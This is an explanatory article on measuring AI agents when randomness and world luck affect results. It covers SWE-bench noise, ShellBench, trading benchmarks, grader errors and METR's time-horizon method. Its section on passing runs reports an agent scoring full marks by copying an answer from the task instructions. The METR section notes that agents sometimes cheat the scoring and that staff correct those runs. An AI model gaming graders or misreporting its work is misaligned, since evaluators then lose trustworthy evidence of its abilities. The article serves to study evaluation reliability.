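# Can AI agents be tested scientifically when luck affects the result?

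## Skill, luck and what makes a test of an AI agent scientific

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies and researchers test agents to learn what they can do, compare them and decide how much work to give them. In some tests, the result depends almost entirely on what the agent does. In others, it also depends on factors the agent does not control, such as markets, match results, donors or reviewers. People disagree about whether these tests can be scientific.

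To test whether an agent can fix a bug, an evaluator copies a faulty program into a closed environment, lets the agent edit the code and then runs a fixed set of checks. If the checks pass, the agent has succeeded. The evaluator can then restore the original program and test the same agent, or a different one, from exactly the same starting point. To test whether an agent can make money, an evaluator might give it 100,000 dollars and a list of stocks and ask it to end the year with more. The agent may choose well and lose because a war breaks out in March, or choose carelessly and profit because nearly every stock rises. The evaluator cannot rerun the year, and Wang (2026) points out in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that a model released next year can never trade on the days that today's live rankings are based on.

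The bug-fixing test also involves some luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is chosen. The two tests differ in where the luck comes from and in what an evaluator can do about it.

### Agents, runs and kinds of test

The word "agent" has no standard definition, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) argue in *Defining AI Agents* that this makes results harder to compare and reproduce. One practical consequence is that a test always scores a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, so the same model may get a different score in a new harness. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same agent at the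 same task can take different steps and end differently. Researchers use the word "seeds" for runs that differ only in these random choices.

A controlled task runs in a closed environment that the evaluator can reset and repeat, with a fixed rule for success. An open-world evaluation is a long task in a real setting, which evaluators run once or a few times and judge largely by reading what the agent did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, give five loose criteria for open-world evaluations: a real setting, a task that would take a person days or weeks, one task or very few, people who may step in when the agent gets stuck, and a verdict based more on the agent's logs than on an average score. No single criterion is decisive, so they include a project in which agents wrote a C compiler in a sandbox rather than a real setting,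 because it met most of the other criteria.

"Forecasting-style evaluation" can mean two things. In the first, the score depends on how uncontrolled events turn out, as when an agent trades shares, bets on football or estimates a candidate's chance of winning an election. In the second, somebody states in advance how likely an agent is to succeed, and then checks. The agent's task may then be perfectly controlled, since the forecast is about the agent.

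Two kinds of chance affect all of these tests. Model randomness is the variation between runs that comes from the model's own sampling and from the computers serving it. World luck is the variation in outcomes that comes from events the agent does not control. They are easy to confuse because a trading result contains both. Wang let agents trade on frozen records of past markets, so every run used the same prices, yet two seeds of the same model still ended 5.2 points of return apart on average. This gap is entirely model randomness, and it is more than half of the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 period. World luck adds further variation, because events that year could have gone differently.

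### The case against open-ended tests, and a reply

There is a strong case for distrusting open-ended results. The outcome depends on both what the agent did and what happened to it, and one observation cannot separate the two. The event also happens only once. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) note in *Business Arena* that nobody can hold market conditions constant between runs in a live business. A second team therefore cannot check the first team's result. Trying again later does not help much, because the setting changes. For instance, more worked solutions appear on the internet, where an agent can look them up. If people stepped in to help, it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the agent. Selection makes these problems worse, because if enough agents and prompts are tried, some will look brilliant by chance, and those are the ones people hear about. On this view, a good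 result in the open world is an anecdote and gives no basis for predicting the next one.

Kapoor and colleagues defend open-world evaluations as early warnings of what agents will soon do. But they concede that such work is "easy to dismiss" as unscientific, with a sample size of one, and that results may differ more between runs than between agents. They conclude that open-world evaluations are not useful for ranking agents.

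A related view is that controlled tasks within a model's abilities can be measured reliably. An evaluator can reset the task, run it fifty times and average the results, and another laboratory doing the same should get nearly the same number. Results may be less consistent on tasks near the limit of those abilities. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of problems that require reasoning and tools. They then calculated how much of the variation in results came from differences between questions and how much from the agent's inconsistency on the same question. With GPT-5, on the two easier levels, differences between questions made up about three quarters of the variation. With the older GPT-4o, on the hardest level, they made up 30%. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of those questions correctly, which partly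 explains the low figure, since questions that an agent nearly always fails produce similar results. Even so, a single success at the limit of an agent's ability is weak evidence, including in a closed environment.

Medicine and meteorology test claims scientifically without controlling luck in each case, which is a reason not to dismiss every test that leaves luck uncontrolled as a mere story. Doctors can't control whether a given patient recovers, and meteorologists can't control the rain, but both fields make claims about probabilities and test them over many cases. A drug trial assigns patients to treatments at random, so that good and bad luck fall about equally on both groups, and then reports the difference in recovery rates. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 200 different days, it should rain on about 140 of them. If it rains on only 90, we can tell that the forecasts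 were poor without rerunning any of the days.

The reply is sound, but it depends mostly on having many cases. We learn little about a drug from one patient who gets better, or about a trading agent from one profitable year. The analogy therefore supports an evaluation with many real-world trials much more than it supports an evaluation with only one.

### Four things "scientific" may ask for

Some of the disagreement is about what "scientific" means. People who call a test unscientific may mean that nobody can repeat it, that its results are reported without a margin of error, that it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure, or that it yields no prediction that could turn out to be wrong. A test can meet one of these standards and fail another.

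Open-ended tests most visibly fail the demand for repetition. *TN 1297* (1994), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely successive measurements agree under the same conditions, including the same procedure, instrument and place, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree under changed conditions, and anyone who reports it has to specify what changed. Evaluators can measure both on a controlled task. They cannot measure repeatability in a live market, because its conditions never recur, but they can run the same procedure in another year, report that change, and check whether the result holds.

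Philosophers and historians disagree about how important reproducibility is to science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* contrasts the philosopher Stephen Braude, who holds that reproducibility separates science from non-science, with the historian Friedrich Steinle, who finds that its importance has varied from case to case. One of Steinle's examples is Otto von Guericke, who built the first vacuum pump in the 1650s. The pump was so expensive and complicated that other people could hardly have copied it, yet nobody doubted his results, probably because large audiences had watched the demonstrations. The example gives some support to open-world evaluators who publish their logs, but Guericke could repeat his demonstration for a new audience, which these evaluators may not be able to do.

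Requiring a margin of error is a more modest demand. NIST's *Statements of Uncertainty Associated with Measurement Results* sets a policy that a measurement is complete only with a quantitative statement of its uncertainty. The uncertainty does not have to be small, so a noisy test meets this standard if the evaluator reports how noisy it is. Many controlled tests do not meet it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

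Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. It is separate from reliability. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is very reliable, but averaging a thousand readings will not correct it. Open-world evaluations have an advantage in construct validity because they can test the task of interest directly. Having an agent run a shop gives good evidence of how well it can run one, while short coding puzzles may or may not give good evidence of how well it can write software. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks, and that about 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in an overview of agent evaluation that an ability shown in the laboratory may not carry over to a particular use.

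A realistic test is not necessarily a valid one. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) let five models trade at live prices with simulated money for 30 days, in accounts that nobody could reset. Among the accounts set up to test tool use, pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by return 21 times over the month, while the ranking by tool use never changed. The model with the highest return, Grok-4.20, had the lowest tool score. Profit was evidently a poor measure of skill with tools. The stable tool ranking does not show whether tool scores are a good measure of trading skill.

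The demand for predictions that can fail goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who used it to distinguish scientific theories from other kinds. "This agent will solve about 60% of tasks like these" is such a prediction, but "This agent is a capable trader" becomes one only when someone says what result would count against it. Open-ended tests can meet this demand if the evaluator writes down a probability beforehand, although a single outcome can hardly refute a probability. One success shows that something can happen, but estimating how often it happens takes more cases, and the number needed can be calculated.

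### How much error more runs can remove

The standard error of an average is roughly how far the measured average tends to land from the value that endless repetition would give. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, in which *p* is the share of tasks passed and *n* the number of tasks:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

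If an agent passes 60% of 50 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the score is compatible with a true rate from 46% to 74%. A second agent that scores 66% on another 50 tasks may well be no better. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks, or 200.

Which error matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of its 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, separates accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The standard error of 7 points applies to the wider claim. If the evaluator cares only about these 50 tasks, running each of them more times will keep shrinking the error, limited only by time and money. For the wider claim, repetition helps only up to a point. Miller works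 through a case in which the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. On 50 such tasks, repetition could lower the standard error from about 7 points to about 4, but no further, because the remaining error comes from the luck of which tasks were picked. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that extra attempts also can't repair an unrepresentative set of tasks.

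The same reasoning covers world luck, with stretches of the world in place of tasks. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent *K* runs in each of *M* independent stretches, such as separate market periods or separate football seasons. The variance of the average result is then roughly

$$\frac{\text{world variance}}{M} + \frac{\text{model variance}}{K \times M}$$

Suppose results typically vary by 15 points from one stretch of the world to another, and by 20 points between runs in the same stretch. The variances are the squares, 225 and 400. With five runs in a single stretch, the variance of the average result is 225 + 400/5 = 305, a typical variation of about 17.5 points. With a hundred runs in the same stretch, the variance is 225 + 400/100 = 229, or about 15.1 points. The extra 95 runs remove nearly all the model randomness, but they can't reduce the world luck because they all share the same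 stretch.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs in one stretch | 5 | 17.5 |
| 100 runs in one stretch | 100 | 15.1 |
| 1 run in each of 5 stretches | 5 | 11.2 |
| 5 runs in each of 20 stretches | 100 | 3.9 |
| 1 run in each of 100 stretches | 100 | 2.5 |

Five runs spread over five stretches give a more accurate estimate than a hundred runs in one. An evaluator with only one stretch is worse off than the table suggests, because the 15 points describe how much years differ, which can't be estimated from a single year. As the evaluator adds runs, the error bar computed from them will shrink, but it will still leave out the larger part of the error.

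Pan and colleagues had 15 models each run a simulated trading company ten times, all in the same simulated world. Lasting differences between models accounted for 63% of the variation in final wealth for single runs and 94% for ten-run averages, which makes the ranking very dependable in that world. They add that finding out whether it holds in other versions of the market would require running the models in several worlds. In a simulator, an evaluator can do this by paying for more runs. With the real stock market, the evaluator has to wait for new data or use past years that the model may already have read about.

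Comparing agents is easier than scoring one alone, because agents that face the same world share some of its luck. If a rally raises two trading agents' returns equally, it doesn't affect the difference between them. But different strategies do well in different conditions. *FORESIGHT-9* (2026) compared a ranking of trading agents from one actual stretch of history with their rankings in nine constructed alternative futures. The median correlation was −0.80, where −1 would be a complete reversal, and the historical winner came first in one of the nine futures. These figures apply to real markets only as far as the constructed futures resemble real ones, but they do show that testing agents in the same market is not enough to make the comparison a fair test of skill.

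The number of stretches, *M*, is also easy to overstate. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, and when Miller allowed for that, the standard error tripled. Similarly, a trading agent that has been through 250 days of one long rally, or a forecasting model that has answered a hundred questions about one election, has produced plenty of data, but the number of independent stretches may be close to one.

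## Running the same coding and office tasks many times

Controlled tasks should be among the most reliable tests of agents. SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, contains 500 problems that people reported in public software projects. Most researchers run their agent once on each problem and publish the share it solves. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, three researchers in Stockholm tested how reliable a single run is. They took six agents (three models, each in two harnesses) and ran each one ten times on all 500 problems at each of two settings of the model's randomness, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

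One of the agents, the model Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness, solved 23.9% of the problems on average. Its runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, and a researcher who ran it only once could have published either number. This was one of the twelve combinations of agent and setting included in the earlier range of 2.2 to 6.0 points.

The gap between the best and worst run depends partly on the number of runs, since more runs turn up more extreme scores. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one run and the average, is a steadier measure. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If a researcher compares two agents on one run each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), because both scores vary. Two runs of the same agent could therefore easily differ by as much as a reported improvement of two points.

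At the median noise level, nine runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of two points. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs each, or 18,000 attempts per agent. One run of each is enough to detect a ten-point improvement, so single runs can separate a weak agent from a strong one, but many published comparisons involve much smaller differences.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the noise for any of the six agents, and for some it increased it. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word), and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable one. In practice, tiny rounding differences in the computation, which depend on things like how a server groups its requests, can change which token is most probable. Temperature 0 can also make an agent perform worse. DeepSWE-preview, a model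 trained for coding, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness.

### How a small difference becomes a failure

An agent reads everything it has written before it writes the next token. Once two runs differ by a single token, the model works from different text in each and may choose a different command. That command then returns different output, which the model also reads. At DeepSWE-preview's usual temperature of 1.0, the median pair of runs split at the fifth token. At temperature 0, the median split came at the 56th token, which is still very early in a run.

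In one example, Qwen3-32B tried twice to add a method to part of Django, a widely used web framework. The temperature was 0, and the first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. In the first run, the model then planned to search for the relevant piece of code. It searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. In the second run, it instead planned to check Django's source code. It searched a whole directory, inserted the code correctly and passed.

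This example shows how a difference can grow, but it doesn't prove that the 94th token decided the result. Each run made many more choices afterwards, and pairs of runs that both succeed also tend to split early. To find out how much the first split matters, an evaluator would have to restart many runs from each branch and compare their success rates. The researchers expect longer tasks to be noisier because small differences have more time to grow, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths. Their expectation is plausible, though an agent on a long task also has more time to notice and repair a mistake.

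### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Three measures describe how an agent does over repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that one run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k is useful when somebody can check the results and keep a good one, as a programmer with a strong set of tests can. Pass^k is more useful when every attempt matters, as with an agent that answers customers.

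Suppose an agent solves a task in *c* of *m* runs. The usual estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where the brackets count the ways of choosing *k* runs from a larger number. If the agent solves the task in six of ten runs, there are 120 ways to pick three of those runs. Four of the picks contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is about 97% and pass^3 about 17%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

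On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. With five attempts per problem, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. From the pass@1 alone, a reader could not tell whether the agent always solved the same third of the problems or had a one-in-three chance on each. The five-attempt results fall between these two cases.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) provide similar figures in *ShellBench* for much newer models on everyday office and personal tasks, such as checking a bill or planning a trip. They based 100 tasks on patterns in more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants and gave each one realistic files, some of them out of date or contradictory. They tested 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each combination. One model did not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs.

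The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of single attempts. In groups of three attempts, it passed at least one 75.1% of the time and all three 48.8%. The attempts in each group used the same task, model, harness and effort level, so differences in set-up can't explain why their results differ. The published figures are averages over the 15 combinations of harness and effort.

If Astra had a 62.5% chance on every task, it would pass at least once in three attempts about 95% of the time (1 − 0.375³) and all three times about 24% of the time (0.625³). The actual results are much more consistent than that:

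| Result of three attempts | Reported | If every task had a 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Some pass, some fail | 26.3% | 70.3% |
| All fail | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Some tasks are therefore much easier for Astra than others, and we can use the table to estimate how much of the variation comes from this. For a task with a chance of success *p*, the variance of a single attempt is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that three attempts disagree is three times that. Attempts disagreed in 26.3% of the groups, compared with the 70.3% we would expect if all tasks were equally hard. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that about 37% of the variance comes from differences between repeats of the same task, and the other 63% from differences between tasks. The 63% also includes differences between set-ups, because a task may be easy in one harness and hard in another.

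The same calculation for all 59 combinations of model and harness gives about 45% between repeats, so Astra is more consistent than average. Even 45% does not make the benchmark's overall scores unreliable, because noise in individual attempts largely cancels out over 100 tasks at three effort levels. Koc and colleagues report that a typical score varied by about 2 points from one round of attempts to the next.

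### How much of the variation comes from repeats

Statisticians call the share of variance that lies between tasks the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between tasks}}{\text{variance between tasks} + \text{variance between repeats}}$$

An ICC of 1 means repeats of a task always agree, and an ICC of 0 means knowing the task does not help predict the result. Astra's 0.63 is moderate on the scale Mustahsan and colleagues use, where 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor. They also found that estimates from a few repeats tend to be too high. For example, the 30% given earlier for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions came from 64 attempts per question, but the estimate after two attempts was 43%. This happens because their method counts chance differences between task averages as real differences in difficulty, and chance differences are large when there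 are few attempts. The ShellBench calculation above avoids this problem.

An agent with a low ICC can still be dependable. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on every task, its ICC is zero because its chance of success doesn't vary between tasks, yet most people would be happy to use it. In one test by Mustahsan and colleagues, on questions that require combining several documents, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o (77% against 64%) but had a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). This was partly because GPT-5 was somewhat less consistent when it repeated the same question, and partly because it got most questions right, so its success rate varied less from question to question.

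Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found more noise in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. They gave coding agents four tasks from astronomy and genomics. Each task had a specialist model available, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images, and the agent had to work out how to use it. They varied the agent's instructions, reasoning, time limit and model size, and how firmly they asked it to check its work. They ran each of the 432 resulting set-ups five times on every task. On the three tasks where the specialist was better than the agent's own model, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeat runs of the same set-up, even after they excluded runs in which the agent made no genuine attempt.

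This 54% is not directly comparable with ShellBench's 37%, because it measures variation between repeats relative to variation between set-ups, while the ShellBench figure is relative to variation between tasks. It is still high, given that the set-ups ranged from no help to a full recipe for the task. Scores varied more between repeats of the same set-up than between different set-ups. The noise also depended heavily on the task. Whether the agent made a genuine attempt was nearly always the same across repeats of one genomics task, but often differed across repeats of the galaxy task, where more than half of the completed runs did little or no better than a trivial answer.

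Agents also differ in how consistently they perform when they repeat the same task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five models in the same harness, and each model attempted 50 professional tasks five times. Results moved between pass, partial credit and fail on 18% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the other three models in between.

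For Sonnet, they also split the variance on a larger set of 87 tasks, and 78% of it lay between tasks. That counts as good reliability, but much of it comes from tasks Sonnet always failed. Of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 all five times. A benchmark can therefore have a high ICC even when an agent is inconsistent on half of the tasks it can do.

### What "within a model's abilities" has to mean

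An agent that has solved a task at least once may still fail it on another run. Sonnet both passed and failed half of its tasks, and Astra did so in 26.3% of groups. People who trust controlled tests often add the condition that the tasks must be within the model's abilities, but this doesn't ensure consistent results if it only means that the agent has solved each task at least once. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found the same inconsistency in 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Agents often failed to consistently solve tasks they were able to solve, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

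If the condition means that the agent solves the task nearly every time, the claim is true but circular, because results that are almost always the same vary little by definition. The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. It is highest when *p* is 50% and falls towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. Tasks far beyond an agent's abilities therefore give results just as repeatable as very easy ones.

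To avoid this circularity, an evaluator has to choose the tasks using something other than the results in question. One way is to choose tasks that an agent solved in five out of five runs, predict that it will keep solving them, and run it five more times. The prediction could be wrong, because five successes are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. An agent with only a 55% chance of solving a task will succeed five times in a row about one time in 20, so an evaluator who screens hundreds of tasks will select some because of lucky streaks.

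Another way is to use difficulty ratings that people set beforehand. GAIA has three such levels, and Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency at each one, adjusting for how often the agent succeeded. As the questions got harder, some models became less consistent and others more consistent. So ratings of how hard tasks are for humans are a poor guide to which tasks will give consistent results.

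An evaluator can estimate an agent's chance of success on any controlled task, including one at the limit of the agent's abilities, by running the task enough times. Easy tasks need fewer runs. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points takes about 100 runs if the true chance of success is 50%, and about 19 if it is 95%.

All these runs need the same conditions, which may be hard to arrange. Sediqin and colleagues took the 50 tasks in their comparison from 87 that they had already repeated with Sonnet. In the first round, 25% of the 87 tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 would have changed in the second round, but 23 did. Some difference between rounds is expected by chance, but this one is large for chance alone, and something about the model or the servers may have changed. Two laboratories that test the same agent a month apart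 could have the same problem.

### Errors that more runs repeat

Like the faulty bathroom scale, a benchmark can have the same errors every time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides these errors into two kinds. A benchmark lacks outcome validity if its grader accepts bad work or rejects good work. It lacks task validity if an agent can pass without the ability being tested, or can fail despite having it.

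Agents can pass SWE-bench Verified with incorrect fixes because its tests do not cover everything that can be wrong with a fix. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit in which this happened on 5.2% of the tasks, and they report that faulty tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. Many of the improvements that researchers report are smaller than 5.2%.

Their clearest example of poor task validity is the airline section of τ-bench, a simulated customer service test. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the right response is to refuse. An agent that did nothing passed these tasks and scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. The do-nothing agent would also get the same score every time. Rabanser and colleagues left 24 of the 50 airline tasks out of their own study because another team had found errors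 in them.

Errors can also make agents look worse. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that after the maintainers revised 28 of the tasks, agents solved several that no agent had solved before. The largest gains came on tasks where agents had been failing because of misleading instructions, unsuitable computing resources or software that had changed since the task was written. Before the revision, repeated failures looked like solid evidence that these tasks were too hard.

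Graders can also add noise. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol grades 90 of the 100 tasks against written criteria, and it is also one of the models being tested. On a sample of individual criteria, it agreed with human graders about 90% of the time. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Some of the 37% of variance between Astra's repeats may therefore come from the grader.

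Even an accurate grader may measure something other than what readers assume. One ShellBench task asks the agent to choose a restaurant that suits four people's budgets, allergies and schedules, and to name the files it relied on. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed only because they did not name all the required files. The strict grading is defensible because the user asked for the files, but the 29% pass rate is a very poor measure of how well agents choose restaurants. When Koc and colleagues stopped grading most tasks on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Astra's overall score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

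Passing runs can mislead too. Sediqin and colleagues checked four things about 84 recorded passes on the professional tasks: whether the grader gave the same verdict again, whether the agent had worked out its answer, whether its final report was honest, and whether the result held up over five runs. Only 19 passes met all four standards. Repeating the runs can't replace the other three checks. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on a medical task by copying an answer from the instructions, although the task required the agent to work it out.

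Repeating a test also doesn't remove error caused by the harness. In the Stockholm experiment, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems in one harness and 34.9% in the other, at the same temperature. The gap was almost 29 points, though the standard deviation of its scores within either harness was 1.5 points or less. A researcher who used only one harness could have repeated the test many times and grown more confident in a score that was a poor guide to the model's performance in the other.

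ShellBench found much smaller effects on average. The five harnesses had mean scores between 42.9% and 45.2%, while the models ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. But the top three models were only 1.1 points apart, so the choice of harness can change their order. Astra scored 4.3 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi, but 7.6 points lower in Claude Code, which Fable's developer, Anthropic, makes. To say which of the two is better at office work, an evaluator would need to name the harness or test them in several.

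## METR's time horizon: measuring agents on tasks of known length

Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks were, since an easier set would have given a higher score. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tries to solve this problem by using the time people take to complete a task as a measure of its difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, timed on skilled people, at which an agent is estimated to succeed half the time.

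METR's chart of these horizons is now one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed over their scores, and that investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down.

People use time horizons to support claims that an agent reached a certain score on METR's tasks, that such scores are doubling at a certain rate, and that agents will soon do real work of a certain length. The evidence is strongest for the scores and weakest for the predictions about real work.

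### From human times to a success curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents.

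METR calculates the human time for a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (√(1 × 4)), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

METR then chooses a harness for the model, adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. Staff check for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures:

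$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a value chosen for illustration. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is about 23%. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39/0.6 is 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below 4 hours, or about 48 minutes.

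The 4 hours in a 4-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon may also succeed reliably on some 4-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than succeed about half the time on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. As in ShellBench, much of the variation in results is between tasks.

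### Where luck remains

World luck is almost absent from these tests, because the agent works in a closed environment. Six runs on each of more than a hundred tasks also average out much of the model randomness. METR (2026) reran five models on the same tasks when it moved to new testing software. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These changes reflect both randomness in the runs and any effect of the new software. They are small compared with the 95% interval for Opus 4.5, which ran from about 105 minutes to more than 21 hours.

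The interval is much wider because it also accounts for luck in which tasks METR included. METR calculates it by drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times. Adding tasks would therefore narrow the interval much more than adding runs.

METR's intervals also leave out error in the human times. They treat each task's time as exact, although it may rest on two or three people or on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the intervals widened by 14%. Errors that all ran in the same direction would matter more. If every human time were too high, or every one too low, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

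METR also ignores people's failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Failed attempts still contain some information, since a person giving up after six hours shows that the task can take longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors published a note on its limitations through METR, saying that many people overstate how precise the horizons are. METR had estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since models tend to find the same tasks hard, but the author saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

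### Running out of long tasks

To estimate an agent's horizon, an evaluator needs tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. METR has had trouble finding enough of the harder ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from late 2025, points out that the leading models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in that range.

A few tasks can greatly affect a model's estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Most of those six tasks came from cybersecurity contests.

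In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had times measured from people completing them. METR estimated the rest, and the estimates are rough. In a discussion of METR's data, a statistician who works with the organisation recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

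The new tasks changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. These were METR's estimates for some of the models on the enlarged set:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
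| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

Newer models soon reached the top of the range. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the upper limit of its abilities. David Rein of METR warned readers to take seriously its description of the measurement as "extremely noisy."

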